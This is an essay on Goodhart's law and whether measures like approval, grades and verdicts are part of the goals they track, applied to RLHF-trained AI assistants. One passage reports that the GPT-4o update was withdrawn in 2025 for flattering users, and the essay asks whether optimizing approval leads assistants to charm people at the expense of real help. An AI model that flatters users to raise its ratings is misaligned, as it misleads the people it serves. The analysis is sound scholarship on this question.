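# Proxies that are part of the goal they measure: approval, helpfulness and grades

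## What does it mean for a measure to be part of the goal?

People who want something hard to measure, such as health, learning or good service, often pursue something easier to measure instead. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what people want once they aim at it. Some measures may not be separate from the goal, although most accounts of the law assume they are. Approval is currently the most important of these measures, because companies train AI assistants to earn it.

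A thermometer reading is a typical proxy. It is evidence of a fever, and anyone can raise it with a cup of hot tea without making anybody ill. *Munchausen by proxy syndrome mimicking systemic autoinflammatory disease*, a case report with a literature review, concerns caregivers who fake or induce illness in a child, and it lists manipulated thermometers and falsified charts among their methods. Other caregivers gave the child a drug that caused a real fever, which changed the child's condition and not only the evidence of it.

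Winning a football match means having scored more goals than the other side by the end, so each goal is part of the win rather than a sign of something separate. A goal from a lucky deflection therefore counts as much as one from a brilliant move.

### Goals, proxies and parts

A *goal* is what a person, institution or designer wants achieved, so it always has an owner. "The goal of the exam" is incomplete without saying whether it is the student's goal, the school's or a future employer's. A *proxy* is a quantity that somebody measures and pursues in place of the whole goal. An *indicator*, such as a thermometer reading, is a proxy that is only evidence of the goal, so raising it directly achieves none of what the goal's owner wanted.

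A *constituent* of a goal is part of what achieving the goal consists in, not a cause or sign of achieving it. If the goal is to win a football match, scoring is a constituent. Training may help cause the win, and singing in the stands may be a sign of it, but neither is part of it. A *partly constitutive proxy* measures, or is, one constituent of a goal that has others.

It matters whose goal it is, because the same quantity can be part of one person's goal and only evidence for another's. For a team's manager, who wants to win, goals scored are part of what he wants. For a scout who wants to know which side has the better players, they are only evidence, and a lucky deflection misleads him. *A stepwise diagnostic framework for recurrent unexplained fever in adults* (Favarato, Aguiar and colleagues, 2026) defines fever by ranges of body temperature, starting at 37.3 °C, so a raised temperature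 is part of having a fever. For a doctor looking for an infection, the same temperature is only a sign of one. The thermometer reading is in turn only evidence of the temperature, since, according to the review, the device and the site of measurement both affect it.

A measure that is only part of a goal can be pursued at the goal's expense, because the goal has other parts. Scoring is part of winning a match, but the other side's goals count too, so a team that scores four and concedes five loses. If a measure were the whole goal, nobody could pursue it at the goal's expense, and it would no longer be a proxy. Calling a measure part of a goal leaves open how large a part it is and what the other parts are. A good deal of confusion about approval comes from treating a part of the goal as the whole.

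A *Goodhart failure* occurs when pursuing a proxy raises the proxy but serves the goal less well than an available alternative would have. This can happen even when the goal is served better than before. For example, a school that drills its pupils in exam technique may raise their marks and slightly improve their understanding. If ordinary teaching would have improved their understanding much more, the drilling is still a Goodhart failure for a school that wants them to understand.

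### Goodhart's law and the money supply

Goodhart proposed the law at a conference in Sydney in 1975, when he was an adviser at the Bank of England. He claimed that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". In the encyclopedia entry *Goodhart's law* (2015), he recalled this as a humorous, throwaway line based on limited empirical observation. Hoskin (1996), in *The 'awful idea of accountability'*, turned it into a claim about every measure that becomes a target. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern then gave it its best-known form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her paper, *'Improving ratings'* (1997), was about the auditing of British universities.

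In the original case, in the early 1970s, central banks wanted to control inflation and looked for an intermediate quantity that they could manage and that moved with it. In Britain the candidate was M3, a broad measure of the money supply that included cash, current accounts and interest-bearing bank deposits. Equations fitted to 1960s data linked M3 reasonably well to incomes, prices and interest rates. Needham (2011), in *Financial Deregulation in the early 1970s*, describes M3 as moving in these years from "indicator" to "intermediate variable". Officials had used it to assess the state of the economy, and now they meant to use it to guide policy.

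In September 1971 the authorities introduced a reform called Competition and Credit Control, which removed the ceilings on bank lending and ended the cartel through which the big banks had fixed their interest rates. Goodhart (2014), in *Competition and Credit Control*, explains that the banks then competed for business by raising the rates they paid on deposits and holding down the rates they charged on loans. From time to time the deposit rate rose above the loan rate, and a company could profit by borrowing money and depositing it at the same bank or another one. Officials called this the merry-go-round. A company that borrowed a million pounds and redeposited it added a million pounds to M3 without buying anything. The Bank made the problem worse when it used one of its main instruments, calling in "special deposits" to drain funds from the banks, because this narrowed the gap between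 the two rates further and encouraged more redepositing.

The old equations failed. In *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, a Bank research paper, Hacche (1974) tested them on the ten quarters from late 1971 to early 1974. The equation for M3 predicted too little growth in nine of the ten, and in eight the error was statistically significant. The equation for M1, a narrower measure of money, had only two significant errors. Needham (2014) reports that broad money had grown by 72 per cent by December 1973. Goodhart judged much of the growth in M3 "artificial" and of little significance for the real economy.

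The case is less clear than its fame suggests. The companies on the merry-go-round wanted the interest margin, not a higher M3. The reform also changed how banks behaved at about the time M3 was becoming more important in policy, so it is hard to say how much of the collapse came from steering by M3 and how much from the new rules. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, reads the law this way, as a warning about regularities that are real but depend heavily on the institutions of the period that produced the data. The better evidence that control itself did harm is Goodhart's remark that, in most countries, the breakdown was worst for whichever measure of money the central bank had picked. Some of the growth in M3 also reflected real changes in the economy. Goodhart accepts that monetary factors fed an unsustainable boom, and inflation later peaked at over 25 per cent.

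A loan that a company puts straight back on deposit raises M3 without changing spending. Both wordings of the law assume this kind of gap between measure and goal. Goodhart's wording is about a regularity, which has to hold between two quantities, here M3 and national income. The popular wording only implies the second quantity, since a good measure has to be a good measure *of* something. Dan Davies, in *goodhart as epistemologist*, thinks that a lot was lost when "statistical regularity" became "measure". His counterexample is a programme to eliminate smallpox, for which the number of infections is a very good measure of progress and doesn't become a bad one because the programme aims to reduce it.

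Recent mathematical work writes the gap down explicitly. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) sets

G = M + ξ,

where G is the goal, M is the measure and ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the discrepancy between them. If ξ is always zero, then M is the goal and there is nothing for the law to be about. The formula also covers partly constitutive proxies, though there it means something rather different. Take a child with a normal temperature of 37 °C and a thermometer that somebody has warmed to 39. M is 39, G is 37 and ξ is −2. Warm the thermometer by another degree and ξ falls to −3, while G stays where it was. Now let G be a football team's winning margin and M the goals it scores, so that ξ is minus the goals it concedes. The algebra is identical. But another goal scored does not by itself make ξ fall; the margin grows by one, unless scoring that goal also weakened the defence.

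So tampering with an indicator automatically cancels any gain from it. Tampering with a constituent, a measure that is part of the goal, causes a loss only if it harms the rest of the goal, and whether it does depends on the facts of the case.

### Why approval is the central case

AI assistants such as ChatGPT begin as language models, which developers train to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. At that stage, a model can continue almost any document but isn't much use for answering questions. Nobody knows how to write a formula for a good answer, so developers ask people to judge answers instead. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback.

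First the model produces two or more answers to the same request, and a human rater picks the better one. Developers collect many such comparisons and use them to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a request and an answer and gives out a single number. They adjust it until its numbers predict the raters' choices. In the usual version, if answer A has the score r(A) and answer B the score r(B), the predicted probability that a rater will prefer A is

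1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Equal scores mean an even chance, a one-point lead means about 73 per cent, and a two-point lead means about 88 per cent. Developers then train the assistant. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Many developers also use ratings from users, judgements by other AI models, or automatic checks in fields such as mathematics where a program can verify the answer.

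The reward model's score summarizes what people preferred. Being true or giving advice that works raises an answer's score only to the extent that raters notice and care. This is why critics of AI are so quick to cite Goodhart's law, and why many of them saw an example of it in the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 for flattering users.

But approval, unlike a thermometer reading, seems to be part of what it measures. Suppose someone asks for help with a letter to a landlord, and the assistant writes a competent letter that the person dislikes and will not send. It would be odd to say that the help was complete and only the evidence of it was missing. Good help with a letter seems to include the person being glad of it, or at least willing to sign it. If that is right, approval is a partly constitutive proxy for the developer's goal of helping people, and the money-supply case is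 a poor guide to it.

The raters are often paid workers who judge answers to other people's requests. Even if the approval of the person helped is part of being helped, a rater's guess at that approval may only be an indicator of help.

### Two hasty conclusions

Optimising approval can be a Goodhart failure even if approval is part of the goal, because the other parts may suffer. The opposite view rests on a principle close to one in a later essay by Davies, *trying to do something you probably shouldn't*, which holds that Goodhart's law applies to intermediate measures and not to direct measurements of the thing one cares about. On his view, teaching to the test is really a matter of not testing the right thing. A reader objected in a comment that even smallpox cases reach an eradication programme only as *detected* or *reported* cases, so less testing would lower the number. That is a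 fair point about records, but the smallpox example would not carry over to approval even if the count were perfect. The number of cases is the whole of what an eradication programme is trying to reduce, while approval is at most a part of what an assistant is for.

The opposite inference is that, because approval is a measure, optimising it must be a Goodhart failure. The popular wording of Goodhart's law makes this inference persuasive. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) describes deep learning, the technique behind these systems, as by definition "a process in which a measure is the target", and concludes that AI heightens the risks of optimising metrics. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) lists tuning a system towards its raters' preferences alongside training it on leaked test questions, and says that both weaken the link between a benchmark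 score and the ability it was meant to detect.

Even for a plain indicator, however, a heightened risk of failure does not mean that the measure must fail. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish several mechanisms by which optimising a metric goes wrong, and anyone who claims that a measure has failed has to show that at least one of them is at work. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome depends on how the discrepancy ξ is distributed, and in particular on how often it is extremely large. With some distributions, pushing the measure further does nothing for the goal (they call this the weak form of the law), and with others it does harm (the strong form). The 2025 paper that builds on their model adds a benign form, in which the measure gradually stops being informative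 but the goal still reaches its maximum. Central banks have largely stopped steering by the money supply and now target measured inflation itself. Goodhart was one of the advisers on the 1989 New Zealand law that began this practice, which suggests he did not think that every target ruins its measure.

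## How can one tell a sign of the goal from a part of it?

A football goal is clearly part of winning, while a thermometer reading is clearly only a sign of fever. A jury's verdict, an exam grade or a user's thumbs-up is harder to classify. Psychologists, philosophers and legal theorists have faced versions of this problem, mostly without thinking of Goodhart's law, and their work supplies four tests. Each test fails in some cases, and it helps to know which ones before applying the tests to approval.

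### Could something else do the measure's job?

One test is to imagine that the owner of a goal could learn what the measure reveals in some other way, and so stopped using the measure. If the goal would be met just as fully, the measure was probably only a sign of it. A doctor looking for an infection takes the patient's temperature because it is quick and cheap. If she had a blood test that was just as quick and never wrong, she could stop using the thermometer and the patient would be no worse off. A football manager can't replace goals scored with other evidence of how well his side played, because even conclusive proof that it played better would not win him the match.

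*Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research* (Kruasom, 2026) describes a similar check that social scientists use on questionnaires. Suppose a researcher measures trust with three questions about confidence, and people's trust causes their answers. Dropping one question makes the result less reliable, but she is still measuring trust. If the items instead make up the thing she is measuring, dropping one may change what that thing is. Kruasom calls the check useful but fallible, and warns against relying on correlations instead. Answers can correlate merely because the questions share wording, and real parts need not correlate at all. For example, goals scored and goals conceded both go into a team's winning margin, even if they are uncorrelated.

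The loss has to be a loss of the goal. Taking a child's temperature may calm a worried parent, who would miss the reading if it were gone, but the reading isn't part of the child's health. One also has to be clear about what is being removed. Suppose a software company scraps its star ratings and interviews users to learn what they think. If none of the goal is lost, *recorded approval*, meaning the rating or click that a system stores, was only a sign of it. But the users still approve or disapprove as before. To test approval itself, one has to imagine that it is gone and that the company still knows how well the help worked.

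The main trouble with substitution is that a part of the goal can sometimes be replaced without loss. A household that needs £2,000 a month can replace £500 of wages with £500 of rent from a lodger and be no worse off, even though the wages were part of its income. In principle, the remedy is to use a substitute that provides the same knowledge as the measure and nothing else, but real substitutes seldom provide only knowledge. A charity might replace its feedback forms with long conversations and find that the people it helps are just as well served. The forms may have been only evidence, or having a say may have been part of the help, and the conversations gave people a say too. So a loss to the goal is fairly good evidence that the measure was part of it, but the absence of a loss is weak evidence that it was not.

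### Raising the measure and nothing else

Another approach is to imagine raising the measure while holding everything else fixed, and ask whether the goal rises too. If it does, the measure is part of the goal. The score in a football match passes this test because scoring again improves the team's result. A thermometer reading fails, since warming the thermometer raises the reading without warming the room.

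Psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, has its own version of this test. Psychometricians call every observed variable an "indicator", whether it is a sign or a part. *Comparing alternative methods of measuring cumulative risk based on multiple risk indicators*, a study of children's behaviour problems, quotes advice from Bollen and Diamantopoulos (2017) to imagine a change in the indicator and ask whether the variable it is used to measure would be likely to change. For example, if a mother's drug use increases, her child's exposure to risk increases too. Psychometricians divide indicators into two main kinds.

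*Reflective* indicators are effects of the thing that the researcher wants to measure. People who are satisfied with their lives tend to agree with the statement "The conditions of my life are excellent", and their satisfaction is what makes them agree. In symbols,

x = λη + ε,

where η (eta) is a person's satisfaction, x is the answer, λ (lambda) is how strongly the answer responds to satisfaction, and ε (epsilon) is error. A researcher who talks somebody into ticking a higher box has raised x by way of ε, and η has not moved.

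*Formative* indicators make up the thing measured, or bring it about. Here the equation runs the other way:

η = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + δ,

where the x's are the indicators, each β (beta) is the weight of one of them, and δ (delta) covers whatever the researcher left out. If β₁ is 2, raising x₁ by one point raises η by two, even if no other indicator moves.

Antonoplis (2022), in *Studying Socioeconomic Status*, defines socioeconomic status, a concept psychologists use constantly, as a person's possession of the social and economic resources that people around them value, such as income, education, wealth and a prestigious job. Graduating from college in itself raises a person's status, and so does inheriting a fortune, even though it leaves their education unchanged. This fits the formative model. A reflective model would require a hidden quantity of status inside people that made them acquire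 money and schooling, which Antonoplis rejects on his definition. Kruasom allows that researchers with a different definition or purpose might reasonably model the same label differently, so neither the label nor a good statistical fit settles which model is right.

Antonoplis also found that 79.6 per cent of the psychology articles he reviewed, published between 2000 and 2019, gave no theoretical definition of socioeconomic status, and that the studies used 147 different ways of measuring it. Some of the results contradicted one another. In the 2016 American election, people with higher incomes were more likely to vote for Donald Trump, and people with more education were more likely to vote for Hillary Clinton. Because income and education are both parts of socioeconomic status, a researcher who uses only one of them to measure the whole can appear to show that high status favoured either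 candidate, depending on which one they choose.

Researchers have to estimate the weights, the β's, from things that status is supposed to affect, such as depression or helpfulness to others. If they choose different effects, they get different weights, and so in practice a different concept under the same name. They therefore can't tell from data alone how large a part of status income is, and somebody has to decide what the concept is for. The same is true of a goal with several parts, where whoever has the goal has to decide.

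Intervention separates the thermometer from the football goal well, but it does not separate parts from causes. Football training passes the test, for example, although it only helps to cause a win. Antonoplis gives divorce and unemployment as formative indicators of stress, yet a divorce causes stress and is not part of it. Bollen and Bauldry (2011), in *Three Cs in Measurement Models*, argue for this sort of reason that the split into reflective and formative is too simple. They distinguish causal indicators, composite indicators and covariates, all of which are variables that the thing measured depends on. One can repair the test by blocking whatever lies between the proxy and what it measures. If extra training had no effect on how a team played, the team would win no more matches. But an extra goal changes the margin as soon as it counts, so there is nothing in between to block.

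The test can also miss parts that count only in combination. If a contract needs two signatures, the first alone doesn't create a contract, and somebody who watched only that step would conclude that signatures don't matter. The formative equation has the same limitation because it adds its terms. If the parts multiply instead, as in η = x₁x₂, raising x₁ doesn't change η while x₂ is zero. Approval may work like this if help has to benefit a person before their approval of it adds anything.

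One cannot carry out the thought experiment for some goals, because nobody has defined them. Higgins, Gillett and colleagues (2024), in *Proxy failure and poor measurement practices in psychological science*, give the example of well-being. Some researchers consider a measure of well-being better if it correlates more strongly with income, good governance and freedom. But well-being might mean happiness, satisfaction with life, flourishing or getting what one prefers. Until researchers choose a meaning, it is unclear why those correlations should count in a measure's favour, and nobody can say whether raising people's incomes, with everything else unchanged, would directly raise their well-being.

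### What explains what?

In Plato's dialogue *Euthyphro*, Socrates meets Euthyphro, who is about to prosecute his own father for murder and is sure that this is pious. Socrates asks him what piety is. After some false starts, Euthyphro answers that the pious is what all the gods love. Socrates then asks whether the gods love it because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it.

Euthyphro chooses the first, and Socrates shows him that this ruins his definition. A thing is carried because somebody carries it, and loved because somebody loves it. If the gods love pious acts because they are pious, something other than the gods' love must make them pious. Socrates complains that Euthyphro has mentioned something that happens to piety without explaining what piety is. Even if the gods loved all pious acts and no others, their love would still be only a sign of piety.

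The British philosopher Crispin Wright turned the question into a general contrast, notably in *Truth and Objectivity* (1992). Judgements made in the best conditions *track* the facts on some subjects, as when careful observers judge a table to be square because it is square, but may *determine* the facts on others. Colour is his usual candidate for the second kind, since being red may partly consist in looking red to people with normal sight in good light. To keep the idea from becoming trivial, Wright requires, for instance, that one can describe the good conditions in some detail. If they were just "whatever conditions make people judge correctly", judgement would count as determining the facts about everything, including the shapes of tables.

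The person who wants a letter to her landlord may approve a draft partly because she thinks it gives the right notice period and partly because it sounds the way she wants to sound. The tenancy agreement and the law determine whether the notice period is right, so her approval is at best a sign that it is. But if she has read the letter properly and thinks it sounds right for her, it is hard to see what further fact she could have missed, so her approval largely determines whether it does sound right.

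Socrates's question has no single answer when approval is only part of being helped, because he was asking about the whole of piety. She may approve of the letter because of the good it will do, while being *fully* helped consists of that good together with her approval. This isn't circular, because she is approving only of the good the letter will do. So "she approves because the letter helps", which sounds like Euthyphro's answer, doesn't show that her approval is merely a sign of help. The order of explanation can rule out approval as the whole of help without ruling it out as a part.

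Wright's contrast also concerns judgements made in good conditions, and a click made between two other tasks is hardly such a judgement. Even on matters of taste, where the user's judgement arguably settles the question, the recorded click is evidence of what she would think if she read the answer carefully.

### Rules that make one thing count as another

Sometimes one thing counts as another because people have made a rule that it does. In *Speech Acts* (1969), the American philosopher John Searle distinguished rules that regulate something people could do anyway from rules that create what they regulate. Table manners regulate eating, which people did before there were any manners, while the rules of chess create checkmate. Searle calls the second kind *constitutive rules* and gives them the form "X counts as Y in context C". In chess, attacking a king that has no legal escape counts as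 checkmate, and checkmate counts as winning. So for a player who wants to win, checkmate is part of success rather than a sign of it, as a goal is in football, and she needs no further evidence that she has won.

It is easy to mistake an official's power to decide for a constitutive rule. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the classic treatment of this mistake in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). In answer to people who held that the law is whatever the courts say it is, he compared a court to the scorer in a game.

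Many games have no official scorer. The players keep score themselves by applying the scoring rule as honestly as they can, and they mostly agree. If they appoint a scorer and make his rulings final, the score is in one sense whatever he says it is, since nothing the players say can change the result. But the scoring rule is still the same, and his job is to apply it. If he records a run when the batsman never moved, because he made an honest mistake or was drunk, the run counts even though the ruling is wrong. In Hart's terms, the ruling is final but not infallible. Adding a right of appeal wouldn't change this, because appeals have to stop somewhere and whoever hears the last one can make mistakes too.

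Hart contrasts this with an imaginary game he calls "scorer's discretion", in which the only scoring rule is that the score is whatever the scorer chooses. The scorer in that game cannot make a mistake, because there is no correct score apart from his choice. A player who calls out a score can only be predicting what he will say, whereas a player who does so in cricket is applying the scoring rule, as the scorer does, although her answer has no official standing.

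If it makes sense to call a ruling mistaken, there is a standard separate from the ruling, and the ruling is at least partly evidence of whether someone met it. An AI company sets such a standard when it tells its raters to prefer accurate answers. A rater who then picks a false answer has made a mistake, even though the reward model still learns from that choice. If the company only tells raters to pick whichever answer they like, it has set up something closer to scorer's discretion.

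Hart did not think the boundary was sharp. Every rule has plain cases and doubtful ones. A ban on vehicles in a park plainly covers a car, but perhaps not a child's electric toy car, and there the official does have to choose. A game can also survive a few bad rulings, but if they become frequent and the players go on accepting them, eventually the players are no longer playing cricket. A constitutive rule therefore depends on what people generally do and accept, as well as on the rule book.

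A guilty verdict is also both a sign of guilt and a part of it. *Final But Not Infallible. Two Dimensions Of Judicial Decisions* (1998) examines whether a judge who finds somebody guilty is asserting a fact or creating one. Searle answered that the judge does both, like an umpire who calls a player out, because some institutions need an authority to end the argument so that the next step can follow. The legal theorist Dick Ruiter saw a paradox in this. If declaring a man guilty makes him guilty, then a judge who convicts an innocent man has spoken the truth. Ruiter tried to resolve the paradox by separating the world of the institution from the world around it, but *Final But Not Infallible* considers this too vague. It proposes instead that the judge takes part in two discussions. He closes the one between the two sides by declaring a result, and he opens another in which he defends that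 result as correct and the losing side can appeal.

"Guilty" can mean that a man has been convicted or that he committed the crime. The verdict is part of his being convicted, because it creates the conviction, but it is only a sign that he committed the crime.

A rule can make a measure part of an official status without making it part of the reason anyone wanted that status. The absence of a rule doesn't show whether a measure is part of the goal, either. Warmth is part of a comfortable room, though no rule makes it so.

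### Fair procedures and fair results

In *A Theory of Justice*, John Rawls (1999) draws a related distinction between three kinds of procedure. It bears on measures because people sometimes check whether a procedure was followed instead of checking the result.

Several people want to divide a cake equally, so they let one person cut it on condition that he takes the last piece. If he wants as much as he can get and has a steady hand, he will cut equal pieces. Rawls calls this *perfect procedural justice* because there is a standard of fairness separate from the procedure, equal shares, and the procedure is sure to meet it. A criminal trial is *imperfect procedural justice*. The separate standard is that the court should convict the defendant if and only if he committed the offence, but no set of rules can guarantee this. A court may convict an innocent man even when everyone involved has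 behaved properly.

In *pure procedural justice*, there is no standard for a fair result apart from the procedure itself. Suppose two friends with £100 each bet on coin tosses at even odds, willingly and without cheating, and finish with £160 and £40. That division is fair because of how it came about. If one friend had stolen £60 from the other, they would have ended with the same sums, but he could not defend himself by saying that fair bets might have produced them. Rawls insists that the result is fair only if people actually carry out the procedure.

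In ideal conditions, having followed the cake-cutting procedure is a perfectly reliable sign of equal shares, but it is only a sign, because somebody with accurate scales could divide the cake just as fairly without it. With the bets, a result is fair only if the procedure was followed, so there is no separate way to check. How closely a measure agrees with the goal is therefore a poor guide to whether it is part of the goal. Socrates's example of the infallible gods suggests the same.

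Trials only partly fit the role Rawls gives them in his example. Many people think a defendant is owed a hearing even when everyone already knows he did it. For them, the trial is both a fallible way of finding out whether he is guilty and a part of treating him justly, so an all-knowing machine could not fully replace it.

### Goals that nobody has defined by rule

Searle's and Rawls's clearest cases come from games and gambling, where people agreed the rules in advance, but most goals don't have such rules. In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) argue that proxies are an inherent risk in any system that pursues goals. Fernández-Dols (2024) replied in the same journal, *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, with *On abstract goals' perverse effects on proxies*. He accepts "proxy failure" as a useful idea for goals that people can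 test physically, such as establishing that somebody has died, and for goals that belong to a system with constitutive rules. For example, checkmate counts as winning at chess, and a bride who answers "maybe" has not got married.

For abstract goals like liberty, justice or safety, he thinks the trouble is that no single standard can capture the goal, and that people forget this and treat whichever standard they have adopted as the only one. In his most vivid example, mafiosi in films sincerely observe Catholic rites without being saints, yet the church survives even though its rites don't guarantee holiness. He also discusses the opening story of the article he is answering, in which French officials in colonial Hanoi counted dead rats. He blames the officials' impossible goal of recreating France in the tropics, where the sewers the French had built were an ideal home for rats. He does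 not think the count was a faulty measure of killing rats.

A measure of an abstract goal can be part of that goal rather than a mere translation of it. Fernández-Dols is right that one cannot settle what justice includes by looking up a rule. But a fair hearing can be part of justice even though no list of parts is complete, just as income is part of socioeconomic status while researchers still argue about the rest. The rat story itself fits this reading. Each dead rat was part of killing rats, but killing rats was only one part of having fewer of them, since the survivors kept breeding.

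### Five cases

The table applies the four tests to five measures. Each row includes a goal and its owner, because some answers would change with a different goal or owner.

| Measure, and whose goal | Substitution | Intervention | Order of explanation | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal thermometer reading, for a parent who wants a child's fever gone | Sign: another instrument would do | Sign: cooling the thermometer leaves the child hot | Sign: the reading is normal because the fever has gone | No answer: no rule applies |
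| Checkmate, for a player who wants to win | Part, although the opponent's resignation would do as well | Part: a legal move that gives mate wins | Part: she has won because it is mate | Part |
| Guilty verdict, for a public that wants the guilty convicted and the innocent cleared | Part: proof of guilt is not a conviction | Depends: another guilty verdict serves the goal only if the defendant did it | Sign of guilt: the court should convict because he did it | Part of being convicted, even if he is innocent |
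| Exam grade, for a school that wants pupils to learn and to qualify | Part of qualifying; for learning, a teacher's knowledge of the pupil would do | Part of qualifying; a higher mark alone teaches nothing | Sign of learning; part of qualifying | Part of qualifying only |
| User approval, for a developer who wants users helped | Probably part: a letter that its sender rejects seems incomplete as help | Disputed: charm can raise approval without doing any other good | Mixed: the user settles the tone and tracks the accuracy | No answer: no rule makes an approved answer a helpful one |

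The tests disagree about the verdict because the public wants the court's declaration to match what the defendant actually did, and the verdict supplies only the declaration. A court that convicted more people could therefore fail the public badly, even though no guilty person can be convicted without a verdict. The exam case is easier to separate, because the grade is part of the qualification but can only indicate understanding.

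Approval is harder to classify as a sign or a part. A user's approval cannot make the notice period in a letter correct. Whether approval adds anything to a letter that is correct and will work depends on what being helped consists of, and we can't settle that by consulting a rule book or measuring a correlation.

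## Is a person's approval part of being helped?

Suppose a tenant asks an AI assistant for a letter that will get her deposit back, and the draft is accurate and would work. The *benefit* is everything the letter does for her apart from her approval of it, and here that is mostly the money. There are three views on what her approval adds. On the *evidence view*, approval is only a sign of the benefit and adds nothing itself. On the *additive view*, approval has some value beyond the benefit. On the *condition view*, the benefit counts as help only if she approves of it, or only to the degree that she does.

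On all three views, a tenant is helped when she benefits and is glad of it. The views differ on whether she is helped when she gets her money through a letter she finds grovelling, or when she is delighted with a letter that does nothing.

Most of the literature is about welfare, meaning how well a person's life goes for them, and much of it concerns governments. Help is narrower than welfare, since a person can get excellent help with a deposit during a miserable year. But helping someone usually means making part of their life go better for them, so the arguments about welfare are relevant to help too.

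### Approval as evidence

When a government considers building a bypass, economists estimate how much the people affected would pay to have it or to avoid it. They take these sums to show what people prefer, and measure welfare by how far people get what they prefer. In *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, Hausman and McPherson (2009) reject the idea that welfare simply is getting what one prefers, because people can get what they prefer and be no better off. People's preferences are not always about themselves, as when someone would pay to protect a canyon she will never visit. False beliefs can also lead people to prefer what is worse for them, as when a man buys a useless remedy instead of one that works.

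Hausman and McPherson still defend the economists' practice, arguing that it only requires preferences to be evidence of welfare. If people are concerned with their own interests and are reasonably good judges of what will serve them, their preferences are reliable indicators of what is good for them. An economist can then use preferences without deciding what well-being is, much as a parent can use a thermometer without a theory of heat. In *Why Satisfy Preferences?*, Hausman (2012) therefore sees little reason to satisfy preferences that are not good evidence of welfare, although rights and justice may still matter.

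The tenant's approval is good evidence that a draft says what she wants to say, but not that it gets the law right. On the evidence view, the developer's only reason to please her on points of law is to keep her as a customer.

Sarch (2015), in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, replies that the defence is unfinished until someone shows that people's self-interested preferences are reliable enough evidence of what is good for them, or at least the best evidence available. This is a bigger problem for AI assistants than for bypasses, because people often ask assistants for help with things they cannot judge. Checking the reliability of preferences is also hard without some independent idea of what is good for people, which the evidential approach was supposed to make unnecessary.

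Even if the defence succeeds, it doesn't establish the evidence view of approval. Hausman and McPherson's examples show that welfare is more than getting what one prefers, but getting what one prefers, or approving of what one gets, could still be part of welfare.

Suppose two novelists ask for criticism of a draft and get the same harsh, accurate notes. Both feel wretched for a week, then use the notes, and their books improve by the same amount. One thinks the notes were exactly what she asked for, while the other thinks they were impertinent and wishes she had never seen them. The first novelist seems to have been better helped, and the difference can't be that she felt better, because she felt just as bad. The evidence view implies that the two were helped equally and that only one of them appreciates it, which isn't absurd but does count against the view.

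### Dworkin on endorsement

The additive and condition views come from the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who set them out in his essay "Liberal Community" (1989) and returned to them in *Sovereign Virtue* (2000). He asked whether a state could improve a man's life by forcing him to live in a way he thought worthless. On the additive view it could. Components such as friendship and achievement make a life good whether or not the man endorses them, and his endorsement only adds to that value. Dworkin holds the condition view, on which no component adds value to a person's life unless that person endorses it. His example is a misanthrope whom many people love but who thinks their love worthless. Dworkin says their affection does not make the man's life much better.

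Dworkin calls the condition view "constitutive". The name is a little misleading, because endorsement is also a constituent of a good life on the additive view. The two views differ on whether the other constituents count without endorsement. On the condition view they don't, just as one signature doesn't make a contract binding if it needs two.

Dworkin has two main objections to the additive view. He thinks it cannot explain why a good life is good *for* the person living it, rather than just admirable. He also finds it implausible that anyone could live better against his deepest convictions than at peace with them. The second objection is weaker than it looks, because someone who holds the additive view can agree that the same life goes better when the person is at peace with it. They disagree with Dworkin only when the life a person rejects is so much better in other ways that this outweighs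 the missing endorsement.

The Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka summed up the condition view as "No life goes better by being led from the outside". In *Perfectionism and Endorsement Constraint*, Sládeček (2021) discusses Thomas Hurka's reply that Kymlicka conflates two claims. The strong claim is that an activity loses all its value if the person does not endorse it. Hurka calls this absurd, because some masterpieces, including Kafka's, did not satisfy their makers. The weak claim is that endorsement substantially increases an activity's value, which is close to the additive view. But this does not rule out a state that pushes people towards better activities, since an excellent activity without endorsement may still be worth more than a trivial one with it.

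Hurka's Kafka example does not quite refute the strong claim. The quality of *The Trial* shows that Kafka wrote something valuable, and Dworkin could accept that while denying that writing it was good for Kafka. But many people would say that writing it made Kafka's life better, whatever he thought of the manuscript, and they have to reject the strong claim.

Dworkin's endorsement argument also does not cover all of an assistant's ordinary work. It concerns only *critical* interests, which are in things that make a life good and that a person would be mistaken not to want, such as being close to one's children. He separates these from *volitional* interests, which are in things a person happens to want, such as sailing well. For most people, a deposit is not a critical interest, so anyone who applies the condition view to a letter is extending Dworkin's idea.

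### Benefits that nobody endorses

Suppose a nurse vaccinates a baby girl against measles. The baby screams at the injection, then grows up healthy and never thinks about it. The vaccination plainly benefited her, and it would be strange to say that nobody helped her. But the condition view, as it stands, implies that the vaccination didn't help her, because she never approved of it.

Defenders of the condition view can answer that a vaccine is only a means. It kept the child alive to have friendships and work that she does endorse, and those are the parts of her life that need endorsing. This reply fits Dworkin's interest in what makes a life good rather than what keeps it going. It is less convincing if the vaccine gave the child two healthier years but she then died in an accident at three, too young to have endorsed anything. Defenders could say instead that she would have approved if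 she had been able to understand. But an approval that never took place cannot be part of what she received. It only expresses the judgement that the vaccine was good for her, which one could make without mentioning approval.

Den Hartogh (1997) distinguishes two ways a thing can have value to a person. She can want it or find it pleasant, or it can contribute to her well-being, as judged from her own point of view, whether or not she ever perceives that it does. He complains that Dworkin fails to separate these. The vaccine clearly has the second kind of value.

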